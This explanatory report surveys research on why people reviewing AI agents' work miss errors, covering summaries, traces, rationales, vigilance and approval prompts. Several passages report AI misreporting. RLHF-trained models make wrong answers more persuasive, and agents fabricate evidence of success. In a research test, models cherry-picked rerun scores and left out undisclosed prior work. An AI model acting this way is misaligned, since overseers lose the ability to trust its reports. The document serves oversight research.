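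In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models on two tasks. In one, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long text. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, and they could write and run their own tests. RLHF training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. The students accepted 30% of wrong programs before the training and 48% after it. For wrong answers about the texts, acceptance rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. The evaluators did not put in less effort, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

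The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train on, so they simulated a hurried reviewer by rewarding the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed a student's first test. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the student's tests. They were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on testing.

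Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on part of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after examining the code behind the experiments. In the reading task, the training software had cut each text off after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the texts averaged about 5,000. In most cases the model being trained could not have worked out the answer from what remained, and the scoring model was not given the text at all, so a persuasive guess was about the best the model being trained could produce.

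Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the reading experiment with the full texts and a newer model, and this time training clearly raised the share of correct answers. They did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team replied that cutting texts short is common in training, and that real evaluators in a hurry can't check a long text either.

The programming result has held up better. The software cut short only about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if this and similar faults explained most of the effect. So there is reasonable evidence that a model rewarded for passing a few simple checks can get better at passing them without getting better at the task. Neither team measured how strong the effect is in current agents.

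### What the surviving errors look like

Studies of failed agent work each use their own categories, but most of the errors that a quick look would miss fit into five groups. The purchasing analyst could meet any of them:

| Error | In the invoice comparison | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Twelve scanned invoices would not open, so the agent left them out | Counting the invoices in the result |
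| Wrong assumption | The agent took every price to be in dollars, but two suppliers bill in euros | Opening one invoice from each supplier |
| Misread requirement | The agent compared prices with last month's instead of last year's | Working out one price change by hand |
| Early fault | The agent merged two suppliers with similar names before it calculated anything | Checking the list of suppliers first |
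| Invented fact | The agent filled a gap with a plausible price | Tracing the price back to an invoice |

The groups overlap, since an early fault may also be a wrong assumption or an invention. Early faults have their own row because their position in the task makes them harder to find.

Omissions are easy to miss because reviewers look at what is there. The best evidence on them comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues, who studied 239 stages in which the code passed the agent's own tests but failed hidden ones. The agent's tests had addressed every stated requirement, and the researchers could rule out an error left over from the previous stage. In 24% of these stages, the agent had missed a case or done only part of the work, and in another 54% it had got the logic wrong or misread the specification. The researchers examined 60 such failures more closely. The specification explicitly stated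 the correct behaviour in 34 of them and implied it in another 12. A reviewer who compared the code with the written requirements would therefore have had the information needed to find the error in about three quarters of these cases.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The most common decisive error, found in 31% of the runs, was a wrong assumption that the agent had not checked. In 24% the agent lacked necessary knowledge, and in 15% it neglected a requirement it had been given. The models date from 2025, so current agents may fail in different proportions.

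One of these runs shows how a wrong assumption can pass a check. The agent had to create a shared folder in a particular place. It tried to use a program that gives administrator rights and got an error saying the program was not installed. The agent took this to mean that it lacked permission, so it created the folder somewhere else. It then set the access rules and checked them, and they were all correct. Anyone reading the result of that check would have seen a correctly configured folder, but in the wrong place.

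Agents also often misread requirements in everyday use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something. In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings, the request had left out something important. One agent took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, when the developer wanted separate pages. These figures cover only errors that developers noticed and objected to, so they don't show how many misreadings went unnoticed.

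### Faults that later steps build on

Errors in long tasks tend to start early and become visible much later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs from existing public collections, mostly of agent teams answering research questions. In the 88 research runs, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and its effect became visible only after another two thirds of the run. Zhao and colleagues found a similar delay in coding agents. In the median run of 27 steps, the decisive error came at step 7 and its first visible sign at around step 16.

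In 72% of the 95 runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. In one, an agent assigned to verify the results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A person might have caught errors like this one by reading the whole trace, but not by reading only the final answer.

These figures warrant caution for two reasons. First, an AI, Claude, did the annotation. In 59% of the runs where a comparison was possible, it placed the start of the fault within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked, although the two labels don't mean quite the same thing. Second, the study included no successful runs, so it can't show how often contradictory evidence turns up in them.

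The clearest evidence that early errors harm later work comes from *FeatureArc*, where each stage extended the agent's own earlier code. The agent's new code passed the hidden tests 70% of the time when the previous stage had passed, but only 23% of the time when it had failed. Differences in task difficulty explain little of this gap, which was almost as large when Wang, Wu and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents got the first stage right in 63% of runs and the whole feature right in 28.5%.

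When people skim, it matters which part of the work they check. Of the 273 runs that passed the tests for the last stage, 69 failed when the researchers tested the whole feature. A reviewer who checked only the latest addition would have wrongly approved about a quarter of those runs, however carefully they checked it.

### Invented facts

An agent can invent a fact as its first mistake or to cover up an earlier one. In 26% of the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced, the trouble began when an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it never ran. In the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, inventions usually came later. Agents presented false evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and in most of these they started only after the run could no longer succeed. This false evidence often ends up in the summary, so the summary is least reliable when the work has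 gone worst.

An agent can also invent something without any sign of trouble. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. In one case, a faulty character in some collected text broke a request to a language model, and a logging mistake put error messages where findings from the owner's notes should have been. The model then looked for patterns in these supposed findings and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system delivered the analysis as a routine digest. Sending the log messages somewhere else fixed the problem.

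The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, and these kept passing during most of the incidents. According to Wu, people noticed about 70% of the failures by reading the output as a customer would. For example, they thought a digest looked shallow or wondered why yesterday's analysis had not arrived.

Wu's results don't show that people are better than tests at finding errors, because Wu included only failures that had already got past the automated checks. The results also leave out failures that nobody has noticed yet, and including them would lower the readers' share. The 70% is a rough figure from one system, and the owner and an AI assistant classified the incidents without an independent check.

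Reading as a customer can also be slow to catch failures. Some of the failures lasted for weeks, the longest for 60 days. This way of reading also depends on knowing what to expect. The purchasing analyst would soon notice if the spreadsheet were missing a supplier she phones every week, but she would be much less likely to notice a wrong price from a supplier she has never dealt with.

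## Why can a summary raise confidence without raising accuracy?

Besides the finished work, a reviewer usually has the agent's own account of how it was done, either a trace or a summary. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well such accounts help people find errors. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were already familiar with AI agents.

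### What people missed with a full trace

The researchers first had participants run three jobs at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could see the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser. They could also correct the agent or take over. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations.

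Only one of the nine pizza orders went wrong. That participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two. Reading the log more carefully would not have helped, because it was clear and consistent, so the participant needed to look at the cart.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but they did not reach the right answer either. Most of the recipe lists were wrong because the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible on the screen.

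Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several read it only if something in the final answer seemed wrong. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted the result anyway.

### Three shorter accounts of the same work

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three summaries. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short text about the answer and how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots. The specification had one list of requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one completed, and another of assumptions that affected the answer, for example that a family buying a museum membership did not want to bring guests.

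Twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, judged finished answers with all three designs. They could still open the full trace. Each design came with two wrong answers and one correct one, and the reported percentages convert to these counts:

| Summary | Accurate verdicts on wrong answers | Accurate verdicts on correct answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
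| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each design had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's may have been harder. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some complained that the lists gave too little information about how the agent had worked, but this may partly explain the benefit, since it led them to look at the details.

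### A better interface that caught no more errors

For the last study, the researchers linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that this was unknown, and a red cross meant that the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original Magentic-UI display and four with the new interface. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

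| Measure | Original display | New interface | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate verdicts, all answers | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
| Time taken when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The effect size g, known as Hedges' g, expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the results. This makes it possible to compare effects measured in seconds with effects measured in points. For the time and confidence figures in the table, the formula is

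g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ is the average with the new interface, M₂ is the average with the original display, s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. For confidence after a missed error, s is about 1.34 and J about 0.96, so g = 0.96 × (4.82 − 3.64) / 1.34 = 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A minus sign means that the measure fell.

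With so few participants, all three estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the true effect could be a real improvement or some harm. The interval for time, −1.54 to 0.12, also includes zero. The interval for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

According to the study's averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. The two extra accurate verdicts with the new interface were both on correct answers that participants had wrongly rejected with the original display. In this sample, the new interface made error detection faster but did not improve the detection rate.

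Participants' confidence helped to tell correct answers from wrong ones with the original display, but not with the new interface. When participants accepted an answer with the original display, their average confidence was 5.05 if it was correct and 3.64 if it was wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82. The averages for wrong answers are based on 11 missed errors per interface, so the comparison needs repeating with more people.

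Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported it as met. They also point out that many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have evened out their accuracy across the two displays. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday work.

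### How an account hides an error

A summary leaves out details, and the error may be in one of them. A flowchart box labelled "find ticket prices" would look the same whether the agent had found the youth price or estimated it. Grouping many small steps into one makes the account easier to follow, but the first errors it hides are mistakes in carrying out a single step. The summary can be accurate at its level of detail and still not show that anything went wrong.

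People also treat a sensible process as proof of a correct result. Six participants in the comparison of summaries accepted a wrong answer partly because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. One of them wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Looking at the process can help when the agent has skipped something. Another participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, as the task required. But an agent can still carry out a good plan badly. If a plan has 20 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 will succeed in only 67% of runs, although the plan looks equally good in every run.

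A summary usually doesn't show which sources the agent never consulted. The aquarium charges residents of Washington State a different price, but visitors have to tick a box to claim it. The agent did not tick the box, so it consistently treated the family as non-residents. For a children's museum in the same city, whose website lists every price on one page, it consistently treated its users as residents. Someone reading a summary might miss either assumption. Only two participants noticed the aquarium assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

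A reviewer can check a stated price against a screenshot, but a search the agent never ran leaves nothing to check. One participant said of the agent's search, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Participants often checked what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. A summary full of small, correct, checkable facts could therefore make reviewers feel thorough without helping them find the mistake.

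### When written reasons persuade

An account can also win agreement because it is well written. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, using a real competition run by MIT Solve. They had 72 experts and 156 community screeners decide which of 48 entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity were good enough for the next round.

Screeners made some decisions without AI. For others, they saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, either by itself or with a written rationale. Each screener worked under two of these three conditions, assigned at random. Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry with either kind of AI help.

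When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern facts a screener can look up. Experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the experiment, covers 3,002 decisions. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, but adding rationales didn't improve the decisions further. There were also signs that the rationales led screeners to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries.

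Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's article from August 2026 on the same experiment, is less favourable to the rationales. It reports that people agreed with GPT-4 roughly 75% of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54% for people who never saw a recommendation, so most of the extra agreement came from the recommendation itself. It also reports that rationales cancelled the accuracy gain from bare recommendations, judged against the verdicts of four experts. This conflicts with the 2025 paper, in which screeners with rationales still did better than people alone. In both accounts, adding a rationale to a recommendation did not improve people's decisions.

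Screeners who clicked more on an objective reason for failing an entry were more likely to overrule GPT-4, particularly when they had a rationale. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that clicking improved their judgement, because people who already had doubts may have clicked more. Still, a reader can check a reason that states a fact. The purchasing analyst can test "this supplier raised its price by 8%" against two invoices. She would find it much harder to test "this increase is in line with the market", which could persuade her just as well.

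Longer reasoning may not make people more critical. In an experiment with 752 people, *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing an AI's reasoning increased trust and agreement, whether the reasoning was brief or extensive. It also made participants less likely to use relevant knowledge that only they had. For example, an analyst who remembers a supplier's letter announcing a price rise might disregard it after reading a fluent explanation of why the price did not change.

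In another experiment, by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues, people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only a number for its confidence, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). The researchers revised the paper in August 2026, keeping these figures but removing the word "persuasion". The differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The result is suggestive at best and does not establish that a confidence score is safer than an explanation.

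Some people do benefit from explanations. The trade publication DHInsights describes a study in which explanations from a language model made physicians' confidence better match whether their diagnoses were right, though the diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. The new Magentic-UI interface had the opposite effect. The physicians had the background knowledge to judge an explanation's content, which may explain the difference.

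Even an answer without much explanation can make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions. The researchers arranged for the AI's advice to be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to the advice almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

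Because the advice was always wrong, these experiments cannot show how much AI harms accuracy in ordinary use. They are still relevant to review, where "I can't tell from this" is often the right verdict. Participants in the final Magentic-UI study could answer only "yes" or "no", so they could express that verdict only by reporting low confidence. The new interface made them less likely to do so when they had missed an error.

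### Reports that are better than the work

All of these problems can arise even when an agent reports its work as accurately as it can. The reviewer is also relying on the agent's own account to check its work. If the agent mistakes a failed click for a successful one, its log will contain the same mistake, as probably happened with the shopping cart. If the final report agrees with the log, that agreement isn't independent evidence that the click worked.

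Agents also write reports that are more favourable than their own records justify. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

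Both models reported scores that overstated how well their methods worked. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose results differ slightly by chance. If a useless method's scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, the best of five runs will be, on average, about 2.3 points above the method's average score. A reader who sees only the best score will mistake those points for an improvement.

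The trace contained the information needed to see through this. Fable 5's working record described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of a model saved during training). Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reviewer could have checked every sentence, found little to object to, and still reached the wrong conclusion.

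Newer models had the same fault. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it probably knew from its training data. It searched the code it had been given for the method's name but did not mention the method in its account of the work. The researchers concluded that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which would take away much of the time saved.

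*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also from 2026, describes agents carrying out two research projects from start to finish. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The agents may not have misreported anything, but a reader could not tell from "the project is finished" whether the research was sound.

Two models on one task are too few to show how common overstated reports are. The closest figure comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found false evidence of success in 26% of failed coding runs by models from 2025. But a reviewer needs to know what share of reported successes are false. If 30 of 100 runs failed, about 8 of the failures would come with false evidence of success. If every other failure was obvious, the reviewer would see 78 apparent successes, of which about 10% would be false.

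An accurate report can accompany wrong work. In *FeatureArc*, agents' code often passed all their own tests but failed the hidden ones, so the agents could have truthfully reported that their tests passed. Training agents to report honestly would remove the false evidence but not these unreported defects.

### Why the full trace is not the answer

Reviewers can't avoid summaries by reading the trace instead, because the trace of a long task is too long to read. Suppose the analyst's agent logged three actions for each of her 400 invoices. At 5 seconds per entry, she would need 100 minutes to read all 1,200. Even then, she would not catch a misread price, because the trace would show the price as the agent misread it.

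She would do better to spend the time checking invoices. If comparing an invoice with the spreadsheet takes 30 seconds, she can check 200 in those 100 minutes and find, on average, half of the wrong prices. A trace is most useful when it helps her find the invoices worth checking.

In the comparison of summaries, participants who worked with Magentic-UI ranked the full display last for overall preference but first for how well it supported checking. Their confidence in it was only partly justified, since people using the same kind of display in the final study still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a display should give an overview and then help people find the details, because no single level of detail works for everything.

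### What makes a summary checkable

A reviewer can check a summary when its claims lead to evidence outside the agent's own account and when it states what is missing. For the invoice comparison, the half page would need something like this:

| Content | Example | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| The task as the agent understood it | Each price compared with the same month last year | Correct a misreading before looking at any numbers |
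| Coverage | 388 invoices opened, with links to the 12 that would not open | Open the 12 |
| Assumptions and alternatives | All prices treated as dollars, though two suppliers may bill in euros | Look at one invoice from each |
| Information not found | Three prices missing and their cells left blank | Ask the suppliers |
| Evidence | Every price linked to its invoice | Compare any price with its source |
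| Attempts and changes | Supplier names merged after the first comparison failed | Check the merged names |
| Final state | Number of suppliers counted in the saved spreadsheet | Compare it with her own list |

Most of these items are based on participants' requests or problems they ran into. Participants praised the lists of assumptions and asked for the important ones to come first. They wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found, and they valued links to the live website because a screenshot shows only what the agent chose to look at. Some wanted to see how the agent had changed its plan. The record of attempts would have revealed the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test.

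The last item would have caught the error in the shopping cart. The log recorded the agent's own account of what it had added, but counting the items on the cart page afterwards would have given two. Ordinary software can often make such counts without relying on the agent. For example, it can easily count the files in a folder or the rows in a spreadsheet, and the results are hard to explain away.

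A tick that means "the agent reports doing this" looks the same as one that means "someone or something else confirmed this", and a reader in a hurry will probably mistake the first for the second. The two should look different, and an unconfirmed requirement should stay visibly open. The Magentic-UI studies did not include a version of the interface without ticks, so this remedy is plausible but unproven.

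A list of assumptions can also give false comfort, because the agent can list only those it has identified. Two participants were rightly suspicious when they saw few or no assumptions. The agent that took every price to be in dollars may never have recognized that as an assumption. The researchers also wrote the lists in their studies by hand, and automatically generated lists could leave out more. Several participants thought even the handmade version had too much text, so a summary with all seven items would have to limit the details it showed first.

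The requirements can also go out of date. Several participants changed their minds once they saw what the agent had found, for example by adding dishes to an order or asking for a different format. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five were enough. A summary based on the original request would have marked that result as a failure, while one based on a revised request could hide that somebody had lowered the standard. The analyst's manager would need to see both the original request and the change.

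## Why does checking weaken as agents become more reliable?

Links to the evidence only help a reviewer who follows some of them, and people tend to follow fewer when an agent has been right thirty times in a row. Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the 1940s, at first with radar operators. They have found several causes, which are easy to confuse because they all end in a missed error:

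| Cause | What drives it | How it might affect the purchasing analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Time spent watching | She misses more wrong prices in her second hour of checking than in her first ten minutes |
| Rare errors | How seldom an error turns up | She lets an odd price pass because odd prices usually turn out to be right |
| Complacency | The agent's good record | She gets on with other work and opens fewer invoices |
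| Habit | The number of similar approvals | She clicks "approve" before she has read the request |

As an agent becomes more reliable, its errors become rarer and its reviewers become more complacent. Fading attention and habit depend more on how much a person reviews in one sitting than on the agent's reliability, and that amount grows as agents produce more.

### Attention over a long watch

In 1943, the British Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated. He built a laboratory version of the job, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, they detected far fewer jumps after the first half hour, then declined more slowly. Psychologists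 call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline in vigilance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, as did a telephone call or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that managers won't solve the problem by telling reviewers to be careful.

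Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong during a watch. Observers may get worse at telling a double jump from a single one, they may become more reluctant to report a doubtful jump, or they may stop looking for a while. Signal detection theory, which researchers began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates ability from reluctance by counting false alarms as well as hits. In its standard form,

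sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Suppose that at nine o'clock the analyst flags 84% of the wrong prices she looks at and 16% of the right ones. Her sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2. By eleven, she flags 50% of the wrong prices and 2.3% of the right ones, which gives 0 − (−2) = 2. She can tell wrong prices from right ones as well as before, but she catches far fewer because she now wants stronger evidence before she flags anything.

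Klein and Feltmate describe conflicting results going back to 1963, with some experiments finding a loss of sensitivity and others finding only a growing reluctance to report signals. They add that someone who stops looking will have fewer hits and fewer false alarms, a pattern that is hard to distinguish from a mixture of lost sensitivity and reluctance. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, some recent studies have found that reluctance and lapses of attention predict the decline in detection more reliably than lost sensitivity does. If that holds for reviewers, they notice some of the errors that they fail to report late in the day.

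Mackworth's observers could not pause the clock, and each jump was over in an instant, whereas the analyst can take a break and return to the same spreadsheet. These experiments therefore apply best to people who monitor agents live or work through a long queue of results without stopping. They apply less to a reviewer who reads one half-page summary, and even less to the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, most of whom hardly watched their agents at all.

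### Errors that seldom turn up

People can be worse at spotting something when it is rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search simulated luggage for particular objects, and they missed a larger share of the objects when few bags contained one.

An experiment from the late 1960s, which Klein and Feltmate describe, suggests part of the reason. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six disks and said whether one was slightly larger than the rest. Between 2% and 36% of the rows contained a larger disk, depending on the condition. When larger disks were more common, participants found a greater share of them but also raised more false alarms. So rarity seems to have made people less willing to report a larger disk, whether or not it also affected their eyesight or concentration.

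That can be a reasonable response. Suppose half of all wrong prices look odd to the analyst, and so do 5% of the right ones. If the agent gets 10% of prices wrong, an odd-looking price has a 53% chance of being an error:

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.53.

If the agent improves and gets only 1% wrong, the same calculation gives a 9% chance that an odd price is an error. The analyst would now have to look up about eleven odd prices to find one error, where two used to be enough. She is right to be less suspicious of each one, but whether she should stop looking them up depends on how much harm a wrong price would do. At 30 seconds per invoice, checking eleven takes five and a half minutes, which is little time to spend if the error could spoil a negotiation.

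### Monitoring something that usually works

Complacency concerns where people direct their attention. Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues ran the classic experiment in 1993, using a flight simulation in which participants did two tasks by hand while automation handled a third task. Participants missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it kept changing. They spotted failures much better when monitoring was their only job. The analyst, who has meetings and other work, is more like the participants with three tasks.

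In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as an AI gets more accurate, so the two together can do worse with a better AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of the recruiters recommendations from an AI. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, tended to follow its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the weaker AI, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and critical.

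People may also adjust their effort from one case to the next. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants made less effort when the AI was confident in its prediction. But overall they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy. So people who check less don't always trust the AI too much, and they may still overrule it when it is right.

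The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment seemed to check better immediately after a visible failure, so complacency may be easy to interrupt for a short time. A reliable agent rarely fails, so its reviewers get few such reminders.

### Approving out of habit

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Permission prompts are likely to cause it because a developer may see dozens or hundreds a day, and nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts.

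That approval rate alone doesn't show that anyone has stopped reading. If one prompt in a hundred asks for something harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reviewing, and contrasts it with plans, where users reject 39% of those Claude presents for approval. But a plan gives users more to disagree with than a single action does, so we can't tell from this contrast how much of the difference comes from habit.

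Anthropic also ran a controlled test, which is more informative because the researchers knew what a good reviewer should have stopped. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

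The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated checker, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, and the rest of this table follows from that:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The checker stopped 937 commands, and adding the testers' decisions would have raised that to 943. About one in ten commands got past both the checker and the testers.

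About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The checker's detection rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this drop among testers, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Testers who had already got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start. They had also been working longer and had seen more harmless prompts in a row, so fading attention, rarity and complacency could all have contributed.

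Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the checker the default, so it stood to benefit if human approval looked poor. The testers were not protecting their own code. The company also does not report how many harmless commands the checker blocked in this test, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, the bias would have to be very large for the true figure to be reassuring when the test found 13.6%, and the commands were supposed to be obvious.

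Data from ordinary use shows a similar pattern but is weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the checker. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

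By June 2026, 62% of users had also at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Because people find the prompts tiresome enough to disable, the prompts protect them even less than the test suggests.

### Do experienced users pay less attention?

An earlier study of the same coding agent offers a more favourable view of its users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. If this were simple neglect, experienced users should also have stepped in less often while the agent was working. Instead, they interrupted it in around 9% of turns, compared with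 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working to the moment it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting. The company argues that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't mean approving every step.

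The figures fit that interpretation, but they also fit others, several of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. New users have to approve each action by default, so part of the change may only reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences. The comparison also covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from others since their first session.

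Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If that mix is the same at every level of experience, users interrupted to supply context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns when they were new and 2.9% when they were experienced. That is a real increase, but the study does not count the errors they missed.

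Interrupting also works better for some errors than for others. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after a minute and lose little work, but an email to a customer is sent before anyone can react. Anthropic's August test concerned single dangerous steps, while the February study is mostly evidence about steering longer runs, so they don't contradict each other. A person might be poor at handling approval prompts and still be quite good at noticing that a task has gone off course.

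Anthropic warns that these habits may not carry over to other fields. Software is unusually easy to test and compare before release, but checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. The purchasing analyst could interrupt her agent if she saw it open the wrong folder, but she would have no reason to if a wrong price appeared in a column of 400.

### Paying people to stay alert

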